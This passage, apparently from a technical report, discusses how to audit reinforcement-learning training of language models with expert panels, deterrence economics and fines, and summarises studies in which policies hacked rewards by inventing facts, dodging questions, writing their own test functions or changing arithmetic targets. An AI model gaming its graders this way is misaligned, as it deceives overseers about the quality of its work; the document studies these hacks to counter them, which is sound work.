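The proxy grader scores all 10,000 arguments, and combining those scores with the philosophers' 200 grades can give more precise estimates than the 200 grades alone. Using only the proxy's scores would be a mistake. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested uncorrected machine predictions on several real problems, and in every one the resulting confidence interval missed the true value.

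The method that gives that work its name uses the expert grades to correct the machine's. In one form, the estimate of what the philosophers' average would be if they graded everything is

$$\hat\theta=\bar h+\lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{all}}-\bar g_{\text{sample}})$$

where $\bar h$ is the philosophers' average on the sample, and the two $\bar g$ terms are the machine's averages on all the arguments and on the sample. On the hospital's 200 arguments, the philosophers' average was 0.61 and the grader's was 0.82. Suppose the grader's average over all 10,000 is 0.80. The sample then happened to contain slightly better arguments than usual, at least in the grader's opinion. If $\lambda$ is 1, the estimate falls by the full 0.02, to 0.59. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, it falls to 0.60.

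The weight $\lambda$ reflects how well the machine's scores predict the philosophers' grades. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, any fixed $\lambda$ gives an unbiased estimate even when the machine is biased. If the machine adds 0.2 to every score, the addition appears in both machine averages and cancels out.

The savings are modest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that the method can multiply the value of each expert grade by at most

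$$\tau=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the machine's scores and the experts' grades. With a correlation of 0.5, 200 grades are worth up to 267. With 0.9, they would be worth about 1,050. Dorner and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no scores, the factor can't exceed two if the judge agrees with the truth less often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. In the earlier work they review, gains rarely exceeded 50%.

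Their limit might not apply to moral arguments, since judging an argument may be easier than writing a good one. But the machine's scores are also less useful when a policy has learned to exploit its grader. In one of the science runs described earlier, all eight answers got full marks in 41% of groups. Scores that never vary can't predict anything, so the machine would be least helpful after the kind of training that most needs an audit. A second grader from outside the training loop should do better here too.

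High agreement doesn't guarantee a gain either. If 5% of arguments are defective, a grader that labels every argument sound agrees with perfect experts 95% of the time but saves no expert work.

Developers therefore shouldn't cut the panel's hours in advance just because they have a good machine grader. A pilot of 30 or 40 arguments would first give them a rough idea of the correlation. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many expert labels such a study needs, and warns that treating predictions as expert labels makes the planned sample too small.

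### Auditing one checkpoint after another

A project that saves a checkpoint every 25 steps of a 600-step run has 24 to audit. Suppose the policy never deteriorates, and each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the audits are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{24}=0.71$$

If the developers test all 24 checkpoints, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they will probably abandon a good run. One solution is to divide the 5% among the tests, so that each has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, but each test then needs about 2,070 arguments instead of the earlier 950. It is more practical to have a machine monitor all 24 checkpoints and philosophers audit two or three chosen in advance.

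Developers who choose the best checkpoint by its audit score and then report that score will also tend to overstate its quality. Suppose all 24 checkpoints are equally good, and the philosophers grade 50 arguments from each. If the grades have a standard deviation of 0.3, each checkpoint's average has a standard error of 0.042, and the highest of the 24 averages will, on average, be about 0.08 above the true mean by chance alone.

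The damage can be larger when each choice depends on earlier results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with pure noise. A simulated analyst received 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and tested it on the same holdout. It scored over 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The score was inflated because the holdout had already been used to choose the attributes.

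An audit of arguments differs in that every checkpoint writes new text for the philosophers to grade. But the developers reuse the panel, and perhaps the cases, so they can still fit the policy to these philosophers' tastes. New arguments graded by the same people won't reveal this, so the last audit should use new cases and at least some new philosophers.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the holdout. If a result on the training data roughly matches the holdout, the analyst learns only that it does. Otherwise the analyst receives a figure with random noise added. This prevented the false 63% in their experiment, but they had 10,000 holdout records. The guaranteed precision improves only with the square root of the number of records, so with 200 expert grades, the noise could hide the effect the developers are looking for.

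A simpler version of the idea suits a small panel. The philosophers tell the developers only whether each checkpoint passed, and stop at the first failure. Over 24 checks there are only 25 possible outcomes, so the developers learn very little that they could fit the policy to. They also learn nothing about how to repair the rubric until a checkpoint fails. The panel can then release its reasons, and the developers will need a new audit.

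### How many philosophers should grade each argument

With 600 grades to spend, a project could have three philosophers grade each of 200 arguments or one philosopher grade each of 600. To estimate an average, the second plan is better. Let $\sigma_a$ be the standard deviation of the true gap between arguments, $\sigma_e$ that of a philosopher's random error, $k$ the number of graders per argument and $G$ the total number of grades. The variance of the average is

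$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{G/k}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{G}=\frac{k\,\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2}{G}$$

For a fixed total of $G$ grades, grader error adds the same amount to the variance of the average whether each argument gets one grader or $k$. Variation between arguments adds $k$ times as much when each gets $k$ graders, because the sample then has fewer arguments. With $\sigma_a$ at 0.26 and $\sigma_e$ at 0.15, which together produce the earlier 0.3, three graders for each of 200 arguments give a margin of ±0.038, while one grader for each of 600 gives ±0.024. A single grader for each of 200 arguments gives ±0.042, so adding two more graders per argument triples the cost and narrows the margin by only 0.004.

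Experiments mostly favour spreading ratings across more items over collecting several ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings for half as many documents. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading labels across items beat concentrating them in all 15 budgets tested, significantly so in 14. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, with a large enough budget, one label per item is the best way to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers. The main exceptions are when labelling mistakes systematically favour the worse classifier and when additional items are expensive to obtain, though another argument from a language model costs almost nothing.

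*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion for some measures, including the average absolute error. Positive and negative grading errors can't cancel out in this measure because it ignores whether a score is too high or too low. Suppose the proxy grader is perfect, and each philosopher's grade is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. The average absolute difference between the proxy's grade and the philosophers' average grade would be 0.12 with one philosopher per argument and 0.07 with three. Developers who report absolute differences therefore need several philosophers per argument, or they will mistake noise in the philosophers' grades for machine error. The ordinary proxy–audit gap avoids this problem because it keeps the sign of each difference, so random errors can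 cancel out across arguments.

The formula for the variance also leaves out habitual strictness, which doesn't average out over a philosopher's own grades. Suppose philosophers differ in strictness by a standard deviation of 0.08. If three of them divide the 600 arguments, the margin of error for what philosophers in general would say rises from ±0.024 to about ±0.09. With ten philosophers grading 60 arguments each, it is about ±0.055. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also found that studies need more ratings, and more raters, once the analysis accounts for each rater's behaviour across items. To measure whether the gap grew, it is cheaper to have each philosopher grade equal numbers of early and late arguments than to hire more philosophers. Strictness then affects both averages equally and cancels out of the change in the gap.

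Several graders are worth paying for when the verdict on a particular argument matters, such as one the developers plan to use as a model of good reasoning. A single grade with an error of 0.15 has a margin of ±0.29, which covers more than half the scale. Averaging three grades reduces the margin to ±0.17. For flags, a majority vote helps more. If each of three philosophers catches 60% of defective arguments and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent, the majority catches 65% and wrongly flags 2.8%. The share of flags that are correct rises from 24% to 55%.

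Philosophers with similar training won't make independent mistakes. If the errors of any two graders correlate at $\rho$, Stevenson's design effect applies again, and $k$ graders are worth only

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, three philosophers are worth 1.9 and ten are worth 2.7. However many join the panel, it can never be worth more than 3.3. This is another reason to prefer a varied panel to a larger one.

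### The cost in hours

If three philosophers each spend 15 minutes on each of 200 arguments, the audit takes 150 hours. Fifteen minutes is at the top of the range Cooper and colleagues reported for short critiques, but it leaves time to write reasons and look up sources. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the grading costs $15,000, not counting time to train the panel or discuss disagreements. At the machine costs given earlier, GPT-5 could apply a rubric to all 10,000 arguments for about $5,200.

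The table gives the hours needed for each aim if each argument takes one grader 15 minutes. The first three rows assume that 5% of arguments are defective and that the developers want an 80% chance of detecting this. The last two rows don't account for differences in how strictly philosophers grade.

| Aim | Arguments | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Find a defective argument, perfect auditors | 32 | 8 |
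| The same, with 60% sensitivity | 53 | 13 |
| The same, with 10% false flags as well | 950 | 238 |
| Measure the gap to ±0.05 | 139 | 35 |
| Measure the change in the gap to ±0.05 | 554 | 139 |

The hospital project could use the same 150 hours better than by having everyone read the same 200 arguments. The philosophers could grade 250 early and 250 late arguments, with one reader for each. This would take 125 hours and measure the change in the gap to about ±0.053. If 12.5% were flagged, about 62 of the 500 would get a second reading, which would take another 16 hours. The remaining nine hours would be enough to test the panel itself on 36 arguments, some with planted flaws and some sound.

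## Deterrence: economic theory and audits of people

Those 150 hours provide information about the arguments. An audit can also discourage bad arguments, as long as whoever produces them loses something when an auditor finds one. Economists have studied this kind of deterrence since the 1960s, mostly in thieves, tax evaders and corrupt officials, and their theory shows roughly how large the loss has to be.

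### The size of the fine

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated crime as a choice people make when it offers more expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. In his account, offenders need not have unusual motives, but their costs and benefits differ from other people's. A government can change those costs and benefits by altering the chance or severity of punishment.

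Suppose a freelance writer, rather than a policy, produces the hospital arguments, and her pay is the proxy grader's score. She can add 0.2 to it by treating hypothetical consent as actual consent. Philosophers read a share $a$ of her arguments and always recognise this mistake. When they find it, they take back the gain, $g$, and charge her a fine, $F$. On average, a defective argument then earns her

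$$(1-a)g-aF$$

more than a sound one. The mistake stops paying once this is negative, which requires

$$F>\frac{g(1-a)}{a}$$

With a gain of 0.2 and an audit rate of 5%, the fine has to exceed 0.19/0.05, or 3.8. A perfect argument earns 1, so one detected mistake would cost her the pay for almost four perfect arguments.

Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, reviews a model of tax evasion that he and Michael Allingham published in 1972. They compared the taxpayer to an investor. Reported income is like a safe asset, because she knows what tax she will pay on it. Hidden income is a gamble, since she pays nothing if the authorities miss it and a penalty rate if they find it. Hiding some income is worthwhile if

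$$t>p\,\theta$$

where $t$ is the tax rate, $p$ is the chance of detection and $\theta$ is the penalty rate. This is the freelance writer's condition in different symbols. The tax rate is the gain, and the penalty rate is the gain plus the fine, so hiding income pays if $g>a(g+F)$. A strong dislike of risk makes a taxpayer hide less, but it doesn't change whether hiding a little is worthwhile.

### Auditors who make mistakes

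Real philosophers make mistakes, so the calculation also needs their sensitivity, $s$, and their false-flag rate, $f$. The writer now keeps her gain unless the philosophers both read the defective argument and flag it, which happens with probability $as$. Her average return from it is $g(1-as)-asF$. A sound argument brings no gain, and the philosophers fine it with probability $af$, so its average return is $-afF$. Sound work is the better choice if

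$$-afF>g(1-as)-asF$$

Collecting the fines on one side gives $a(s-f)F>g(1-as)$, and therefore

$$F>\frac{g(1-as)}{a(s-f)}$$

For the earlier panel, with 60% sensitivity and 10% false flags, the fine has to exceed 0.194/0.025, or 7.8, about twice the fine needed with perfect auditors. The table gives the fine for other audit rates, assuming the same gain of 0.2.

| Audit rate | Perfect auditors | 60% sensitivity, 10% false flags |
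|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8 | 39.8 |
| 2% | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| 5% | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 100% | Any fine | 0.16 |

If the philosophers flag sound and defective arguments equally often, $s-f$ is zero and no fine deters mistakes, because careful work does not lower the writer's chance of paying. If they flag sound arguments more often than defective ones, a larger fine makes the mistake more attractive. That could happen with a flaw that makes an argument look better supported, such as an invented source that nobody looks up.

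Fines on sound work also discourage originality. Suppose the philosophers flag 10% of conventional sound arguments but 30% of unusual ones, because they sometimes mistake an unfamiliar line of thought for a bad one. With a fine of 7.8, the writer's expected fine is 0.05 × 0.2 × 7.8, or about 0.08, higher for the unusual argument. She will write it only if she expects it to score at least that much more, which is unlikely if the proxy grader looks for standard considerations.

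A smaller fine would protect unusual arguments but leave the mistake profitable, so it is better to reduce false flags. The second reading described earlier cuts false flags to 1% and sensitivity to 55%. The necessary fine hardly changes, at 7.2, but the average sound argument loses 0.004 to fines instead of 0.039.

Becker explained why governments may prefer rare checks and heavy fines. Police, judges and juries cost money, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the public. Halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine therefore saves money and leaves the expected fine unchanged. If offenders cared only about the expected fine, the cheapest policy would bring the chance of conviction close to zero. He thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished offenders severely but convicted few of them.

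People with judicial experience often report that certainty deters more than severity. Wang and colleagues found the same when they fined language models. In Becker's theory, this means that offenders like risk, at least over the relevant range of punishments.

The panel can make mistakes, which is another reason to avoid rare, heavy fines. At an audit rate of 1%, the fine would be about 40, and it would fall on one sound argument in every thousand. Philosophers who know that a flag brings a heavy fine may also hesitate to raise one, which would lower the sensitivity that the calculation depends on.

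### Why audits are random

So far the audit rate has been fixed. If the philosophers can choose it, they and the writer are in what economists call an inspection game, where each side has to consider what the other will do. If the philosophers never read anything, the writer will write defective arguments, so they should read everything. But if they read everything, she will write sound arguments, and then they are wasting their time and should stop.

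Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analysed such a game between two language models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers. Except in special cases, the only equilibrium is one in which both act partly at random. For the writer and a panel that never makes mistakes, a simple version of it is

$$a^*=\frac{g}{g+F},\qquad d^*=\frac{c}{v}$$

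Here $d^*$ is the share of arguments that are defective, $c$ is the cost of reading one argument, and $v$ is the value to the auditors of catching a defective one. The writer gains nothing on average from a defective argument when the audit rate is $a^*$, and the auditors gain nothing on average from reading another argument when the defect rate is $d^*$. With a fine of 3.8, the auditors read 5% of the arguments. If reading an argument costs $25 and catching a defective one is worth $500, 5% of the arguments are defective.

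The fine affects only how often the auditors read. Doubling it to 7.6 lowers the audit rate to 2.6%, while the share of defective arguments stays at 5%. Agarwal and colleagues likewise warn that stronger penalties can weaken the incentive to audit. The two sides may not settle at these rates, because players who adjust their behaviour gradually don't generally converge to the equilibrium in Agarwal and colleagues' model.

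The hospital project can avoid this problem by committing in advance to pay the philosophers to read 6% of the arguments, whatever they find. If the fine is 3.8, the writer then has no reason to include the mistake. The philosophers will find almost nothing, and someone may suggest cutting their budget. If the audit rate falls below 5%, the writer will again gain from including the mistake.

The project also has to choose at random which arguments the philosophers read. If they read every twentieth argument, the writer can save her careful work for those. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that firms stay just below the thresholds at which they would face stricter enforcement. In general, when an agent knows that checks are coming, they deter it only to the extent that it can't predict which of its actions they will cover.

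### Audits of villages, taxpayers and municipalities

Field experiments show how people respond to real audits. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface dirt roads in 2003 with government grants, typically of about $8,800. Before construction began, officials in 283 randomly selected villages learned that government auditors would certainly inspect their project and present the results at a public meeting. The usual chance of an audit was about 4%.

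Olken measured theft with a separate team. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The team compared the estimated cost with the spending the village had reported. Because builders always lose some material, Olken also had four short test roads built to measure normal losses.

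The share of reported spending on the main road items that was missing was 27.7% in villages without a promised audit and 19.2% in villages with one. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points across his analyses, although one gives only 4.8.

The effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Most of the villages had not yet had their audit when the engineers took their measurements, and those audited during construction did not differ significantly from the rest.

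This is the same division of labour as between in-loop and held-out audits. Olken's auditors could embarrass or report officials, while his engineers only measured. The auditors never saw the engineers' data, and the villagers did not know the engineers were coming.

Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared in villages where an audit was certain. Olken attributes this to auditors seldom finding evidence that could lead to punishment. They reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were usually procedural, such as missing receipts, and prosecutors rarely charged village officials. In the formula, the audit rate was 100%, but the sensitivity and the fine were both low. Olken estimates that about 6% of the money went missing where the village head faced an election within two years and could lose his job if exposed.

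Some officials may also have turned to favouritism in hiring, which the auditors did not check when they inspected the accounts and the road. In villages promised an audit, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. About 30% of all households had such work.

Olken considers the evidence for favouritism suggestive rather than conclusive. Managers under scrutiny may instead have wanted workers they could trust, but people with many social connections should also have been reliable, and he found no significant increase in their employment.

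Even without a promised audit, the money went missing through overstated quantities of materials and labour rather than inflated prices. The price of gravel is easy to check, but measuring how much gravel is in a road requires digging.

Auditing moral arguments could also replace some kinds of flaw with others. If the philosophers fined only bad inferences and misreported sources, the writer could turn to a selective account of the facts, or to an appealing premise that she knows is weak. The philosophers would notice the change only if they also recorded the flaws they don't fine.

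*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a larger experiment with a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and none of the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The audits and the letters both led people to report more of the income they had to declare themselves, and letters that gave a higher probability of an audit had a larger effect. Almost nobody hid income that an employer or a bank had already reported.

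These results help explain a puzzle in Allingham and Sandmo's model. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, hiding some income pays unless the chance of detection is above one half. Realistic audit rates are well below 10%, so under the model nearly everyone would evade tax. Sandmo suggests that people may not do so because they overestimate the chance of an audit, feel guilty or fear disgrace. Most employees also have little to gain from hiding their wages, because their employers report those wages. The Danish experiment supports this last reason, and the response to the letters shows that people's beliefs about the chance of an audit matter.

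For moral arguments, the nearest equivalent to an employer's report would be a program that looks up every quotation and compares every factual claim with the description of the case. It could catch nearly every misquotation and wrong figure, so a small fine would deter them. The philosophers could then spend their time on flaws that a program can't check.

Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018) that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. Olken's eight-point reduction is larger, at about 30% of what was missing without the promised audits. But Olken measured how officials responded to an audit they knew was coming, while the Brazilian study measured the effects of an audit after it was over.

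### Shaping a policy and deterring its developers

A village official who hears that auditors are coming can change his plans before they arrive, whereas training changes a model directly, without the model needing to anticipate anything. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use "incentivized" narrowly, to mean that training makes a behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

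The update makes text similar to a defective argument less likely only after the policy has written that argument and a philosopher has read and flagged it. If a flaw never appears in the audited arguments, the policy still receives full reward for arguments that contain it.

The formulas for the fine can still be useful. If updates follow the average reward, they make a defective argument less likely under the same condition that makes it unprofitable for the freelance writer. But tax authorities may get additional compliance from people's guilt, fear of disgrace or exaggerated idea of the risk. Developers can't count on this, because none of these factors enters the calculation.

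The usual training method also weakens a heavy fine. Suppose the best argument is defective in the earlier group of eight, which scored 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 four times and 0.3 twice. Without an audit, it is two standard deviations above the average. If the philosophers flag it, it loses its gain of 0.2 and is fined 3.8, so its score falls to −3.2 and the group's average falls to 0. But the standard deviation also grows from 0.15 to 1.21, so the argument is only 2.64 standard deviations below the average. If the fine were doubled, it would still be 2.64 below.

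At an audit rate of 5%, the average push on this argument is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2.64, or 1.77 standard deviations upwards, and no fine can reverse it. Some methods, including the one Wang and colleagues used, subtract an average but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the fine keeps its full size. With either method, the fine puts even the two worst arguments above the group's average, so the update makes them more likely.

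Developers resemble the village officials more than the policy does, because they choose the rubric, the grader and the checkpoint, and can take a future audit into account. There are also far fewer training runs than arguments, so a project can audit every run.

Suppose a careless choice of grader saves the hospital's developers $30,000, and an audit fails 80% of the runs with a carelessly chosen grader and 5% of the others. If the project audits every run, the second formula shows that carelessness stops paying when a failed audit costs the developers more than 30,000 × 0.2/0.75, or $8,000, on top of the lost $30,000 saving. Repeating the training could easily cost that much. If the project audits one run in ten, that extra cost has to exceed $368,000.

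Developers need to know about the audit, and what will happen if a run fails, before they choose a grader, because a surprise audit can only reveal a bad choice after it has been made. Developers might also respond as the Indonesian officials seem to have done, by improving only what the auditors inspect. For example, they could train the policy mainly on the kinds of dilemma that philosophers like to use and neglect the rest. The panel should therefore choose its own cases and keep them secret until training is over.

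Olken also had to consider whether officials might bribe the auditors, in which case more audits might only have moved money from one official to another. The auditors' ratings were related to the engineers' findings, so he concluded that the auditors were not completely corrupt. Philosophers who hope the developers will hire them again have a similar but weaker incentive to give favorable audits. An outside body that chose and paid the panel would reduce that incentive.

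## Training experiments in which audits change the reward

Two studies from October 2026 tested fines directly on language models by letting a more trusted check change the reward during training. Neither used human auditors, and their results on random audits seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues found that frequent random audits with small fines improved a policy that answers general questions. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that random audits failed to stop two policies from cheating on coding and arithmetic tasks.

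### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

Wang and colleagues trained policies with one to two billion parameters, using a reward model of similar size as the proxy grader and the average of two larger reward models as the trusted score. Without audits, the trusted score did not support 41% to 66% of the proxy's gain by the end of training, much as Mahmoud and colleagues found under rubrics. The policies had learned whatever their proxy rewarded. One proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. Another gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent, and policies trained on it left 67% to 98% of factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead.

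The researchers tried audits on one pairing of policy and proxy, where 41% of the gain lacked support. Let $z_p$ be the proxy's score for an answer and $z_g$ the trusted score, both in standard deviations. The difference, $\rho=z_p-z_g$, is how far the proxy overrates the answer. An unaudited answer earns $z_p$, and an audited one earns

$$R=z_g-F\max(0,\rho-\tau)$$

where $F$ sets the size of the fine and $\tau$ is a tolerance. The researchers chose a tolerance that 90% of answers from before this training would have met.

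Suppose the proxy scores an answer at 2 and the trusted score is 0.5, so the proxy overrates the answer by 1.5. With a tolerance of 1, the fine applies to the remaining 0.5. If $F$ is 5, the audited answer's reward is 0.5 − 2.5 = −2. If $F$ is 50, the reward is −24.5.

Wang and colleagues compared audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, with $F$ set to 50, 20 and 5 respectively. The audit rate times $F$ is 1 in each case, so under Becker's theory all three should deter equally if only the expected fine matters. The trusted score was now part of the reward, so the team used two models from another family to measure success instead. These models compared the final policy's answers to 300 prompts with answers from before this training, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which they preferred the final policy.

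| Audits | Win rate | Share of proxy's gain without support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.666 | 41% |
| 2%, $F$ = 50 | 0.672 | 20% |
| 5%, $F$ = 20 | 0.709 | 21% |
| 20%, $F$ = 5 | 0.714 | 11% |
| 5%, no fine | 0.680 | 37% |
| Targeted, $F$ = 20 | 0.731 | 5% |
| Every answer, no fine | 0.757 | None |

Across the three random audit rates with fines, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold rise in the audit rate (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065). Raising the chance of an audit therefore had more effect than raising the fine. Most of the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and quadrupling the rate to 20% added only 0.005. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because each setting had only three runs.

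Rare, severe audits barely improved the outside judges' scores, at 0.672 against 0.666 with no audits, but they halved the share of the gain that lacked support. Developers who looked only at the auditors' own score would have thought these audits a success.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference between frequent and rare audits to noise. Their training method applies fines at full size, and the strongest push away from an answer was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 at an audit rate of 20% and −28.7 at 2%. At the 2% rate, a few heavily fined answers dominated each update. Training may then have discouraged anything else those answers had in common, such as their subject or opening words, along with the fault.

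There is another difference, because equal expected fines don't give equal expected rewards. For an answer above the tolerance, the average reward at audit rate $p$ is

$$(1-p)(z_g+\rho)+p\,z_g-pF(\rho-\tau)=z_g+\tau-p\rho$$

when $pF=1$. An extra point of overrating costs the policy 0.02 on average at the lowest audit rate and 0.2 at the highest. The answer in the example would earn 1.47 with 2% audits and 1.20 with 20%. Frequent audits thus give a stronger average incentive as well as a steadier one, because they replace the proxy's score more often.

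The researchers partly separated these effects by running 5% audits without a fine. This improved the win rate by 0.014, compared with 0.043 with the fine, so the fine accounted for most of the improvement at that rate. They did not repeat the check at 20%, where audits replace four times as many scores. Some of the benefit there may come from better grading instead of deterrence.

### A targeted audit and its threshold

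The targeted audits in the table covered answers that the main proxy scored higher than a proxy from another model family did, by more than a fixed amount. Wang and colleagues chose that amount so that the rule would select 5% of answers from before this training. As the policy changed, the two proxies' scores diverged more often, so the rule ended up selecting 8.2% of answers for audit.

Targeted auditing produced the highest win rate of any partial audit, 0.731, but it used more audits than the random 5% design. Per thousand audits, random audits raised the win rate by 0.0028 and targeted ones by 0.0026. Targeted auditing's lead of 0.023 over random auditing could be due to chance, since its interval runs from −0.010 to 0.053. The extra audits would matter more if philosophers did them, because the increase from 5% to 8.2% would add about 9,800 answers to a run, or more than 1,600 hours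 at ten minutes each.

A fixed threshold may also lead the policy to write more answers that fall just below it, because those answers keep their full proxy score. This can happen even if nothing in the model represents the rule. Economists look for this pattern in tax data by comparing the number of people who report incomes just below a threshold with a smooth curve fitted to the rest of the data.

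Wang and colleagues did the same with the disagreement between their proxies. Under targeted audits, they found 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than the curve predicted, with an interval of 0.1% to 7.5%. Under random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The difference between the two has an interval of −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so it may be zero. The overall audit rate rose during training, so the policy did not avoid audits on a large scale.

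### Checking the groups with the fewest passes

Li and colleagues studied more clear-cut cheating. In their coding task, a quick check runs the problem's tests, but an answer can include its own test function, which the check runs instead. In their arithmetic task, the policy has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can cheat by changing the target in its own file. A slower check catches both tricks, so an answer counts as a hack if it passes the quick check but fails the slower one. The researchers started with policies that already hacked in about a quarter of their answers and trained them for another 40 steps.

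The policy again learns from how each answer's reward compares with the rest of its group. In a simplified example, each of eight answers to one problem earns 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. One answer passes by cheating, and the other seven are honest but fail. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, using the formula that divides by seven instead of eight, as Li and colleagues do. The cheating answer is therefore 0.875/0.354, or 2.47, standard deviations above average and each failure is 0.35 below, so training will push the policy strongly towards cheating.

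The table shows the result of giving it either the same reward as an honest failure or a reward of −1 when the slower check catches it.

| Answer | Not caught | Caught, reward 0 | Caught, reward −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hack | +2.47 | 0 | −2.47 |
| Each honest failure | −0.35 | 0 | +0.35 |

A reward of 0 leaves eight identical scores, so the policy learns nothing from the group. A reward of −1 exactly reverses the original push. In general, if a pass earns $a$ and a failure earns $b$, the reversing reward is $2b-a$, which is as far below $b$ as $a$ is above it.

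In another group, six answers cheat and two fail honestly. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.463, so each cheating answer is only 0.54 standard deviations above average. Reversing this group takes six checks, and each has less than a quarter of the effect of the single check in the first group. Li and colleagues therefore sorted the groups by their number of passes. They checked every pass in the groups with the fewest, then moved to groups with more until they had checked about a third of all passes (28% in the arithmetic task).

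The next table gives the coding results. Ranges cover three runs, and single figures come from one run each, except those for the two designs that almost eliminated hacking.

| Passes checked | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| A third, chosen singly at random | Reversing | 46–56% |
| A third, in random groups | Reversing | 36–52% |
| A third, fewest passes first | Reversing | At most 0.2% |
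| Eight groups with fewest passes | Same as a failure | 46% |
| All | Same as a failure | 1–21% |
| All | Reversing | 0% |

The targeted rule, which chooses groups with few passes for checking, removed nearly all hacking within about ten steps and used about half as many checks as the random designs. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of its checks caught a hack, compared with 44% to 46% for random groups. Hacking then fell, which left fewer passes to check. In the arithmetic task, a single run with random groups ended with 50% hacks, compared with 0.1% under the targeted rule.

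But targeting failed when a caught hack earned the same reward as an honest failure. The checks removed the training pressure toward hacking in the groups they covered, while hacks elsewhere still earned full reward. Hacking then spread to groups with many passes, which the targeting rule rarely selected for checks. Even when every pass was checked, this mild penalty left a hack rate of up to 21%.

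Rewarding correct answers that contain the same trick also helps it persist. With random groups, 84% to 95% of answers in the last ten steps defined their own tests, including nearly all the correct ones. The slower check passed correct answers even if they also tampered with the tests. Philosophers could make a similar mistake. Some sound arguments about the hospital will include the remark that the donor would have agreed to the change, without relying on it. If the philosophers always accept such arguments, the reward will keep favouring the remark, and it will keep appearing in arguments that do rely on it.

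A harsher penalty did not make up for too few checks. With the original penalty, checking a fifth of passes was enough, but when Li and colleagues checked only a tenth, hacking persisted at 40% and 45% in two runs. They then lowered the reward for a caught hack from −2.5 to −11.5. Hacking fell to about 2%, but rose to 10% by the end of the run and to 45% when they continued training.

### Why random audits worked in only one study

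The size of the penalty explains much of the disagreement. In the coding task, a pass earned 3.5, an honest failure 0.5 and a caught hack −2.5. If a third of passes are checked at random, a hack earns on average

$$0.67\times3.5+0.33\times(-2.5)=1.52$$

which is three times what an honest failure earns. Cheating still paid. By the rule for perfect auditors given earlier, the fine had to exceed 3 × 0.67/0.33, or about 6.1, on top of the lost gain. Li and colleagues' fine was 3. It was large enough in groups where they checked every pass, because there detection was certain.

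Wang and colleagues, by contrast, increased the fine as audits became rarer, so that overrating beyond the tolerance never brought a net gain on average. Random checks also worked in the arithmetic task when Li and colleagues made a similar change. They lowered the reward for a caught hack from −0.8 to −5.94 to compensate for checking only 28% of passes, and hacking fell below 1% in all three runs.

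The resulting policies, however, solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than policies trained with the targeted checks. A second random design with enlarged corrections lost 8 to 12 points. Checking every pass gives the policy the same average update as these designs, yet its results stayed within about two points of the targeted checks. Li and colleagues conclude that the second design lost accuracy because of chance variation in the updates and the way it distributed the checks. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that rare, large penalties teach a policy less well than frequent, small ones.

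The tasks also differ in the kinds of fault they produce. A coding answer either cheats or doesn't, and one trick can spread to most of a policy's answers within a few dozen steps. In chat, overrating builds up from layout, length, invented details and other habits that each raise the score slightly. Moral arguments probably contain both kinds of fault. Treating hypothetical consent as actual consent is a distinct mistake that could spread quickly, while padding and one-sided emphasis come in degrees.

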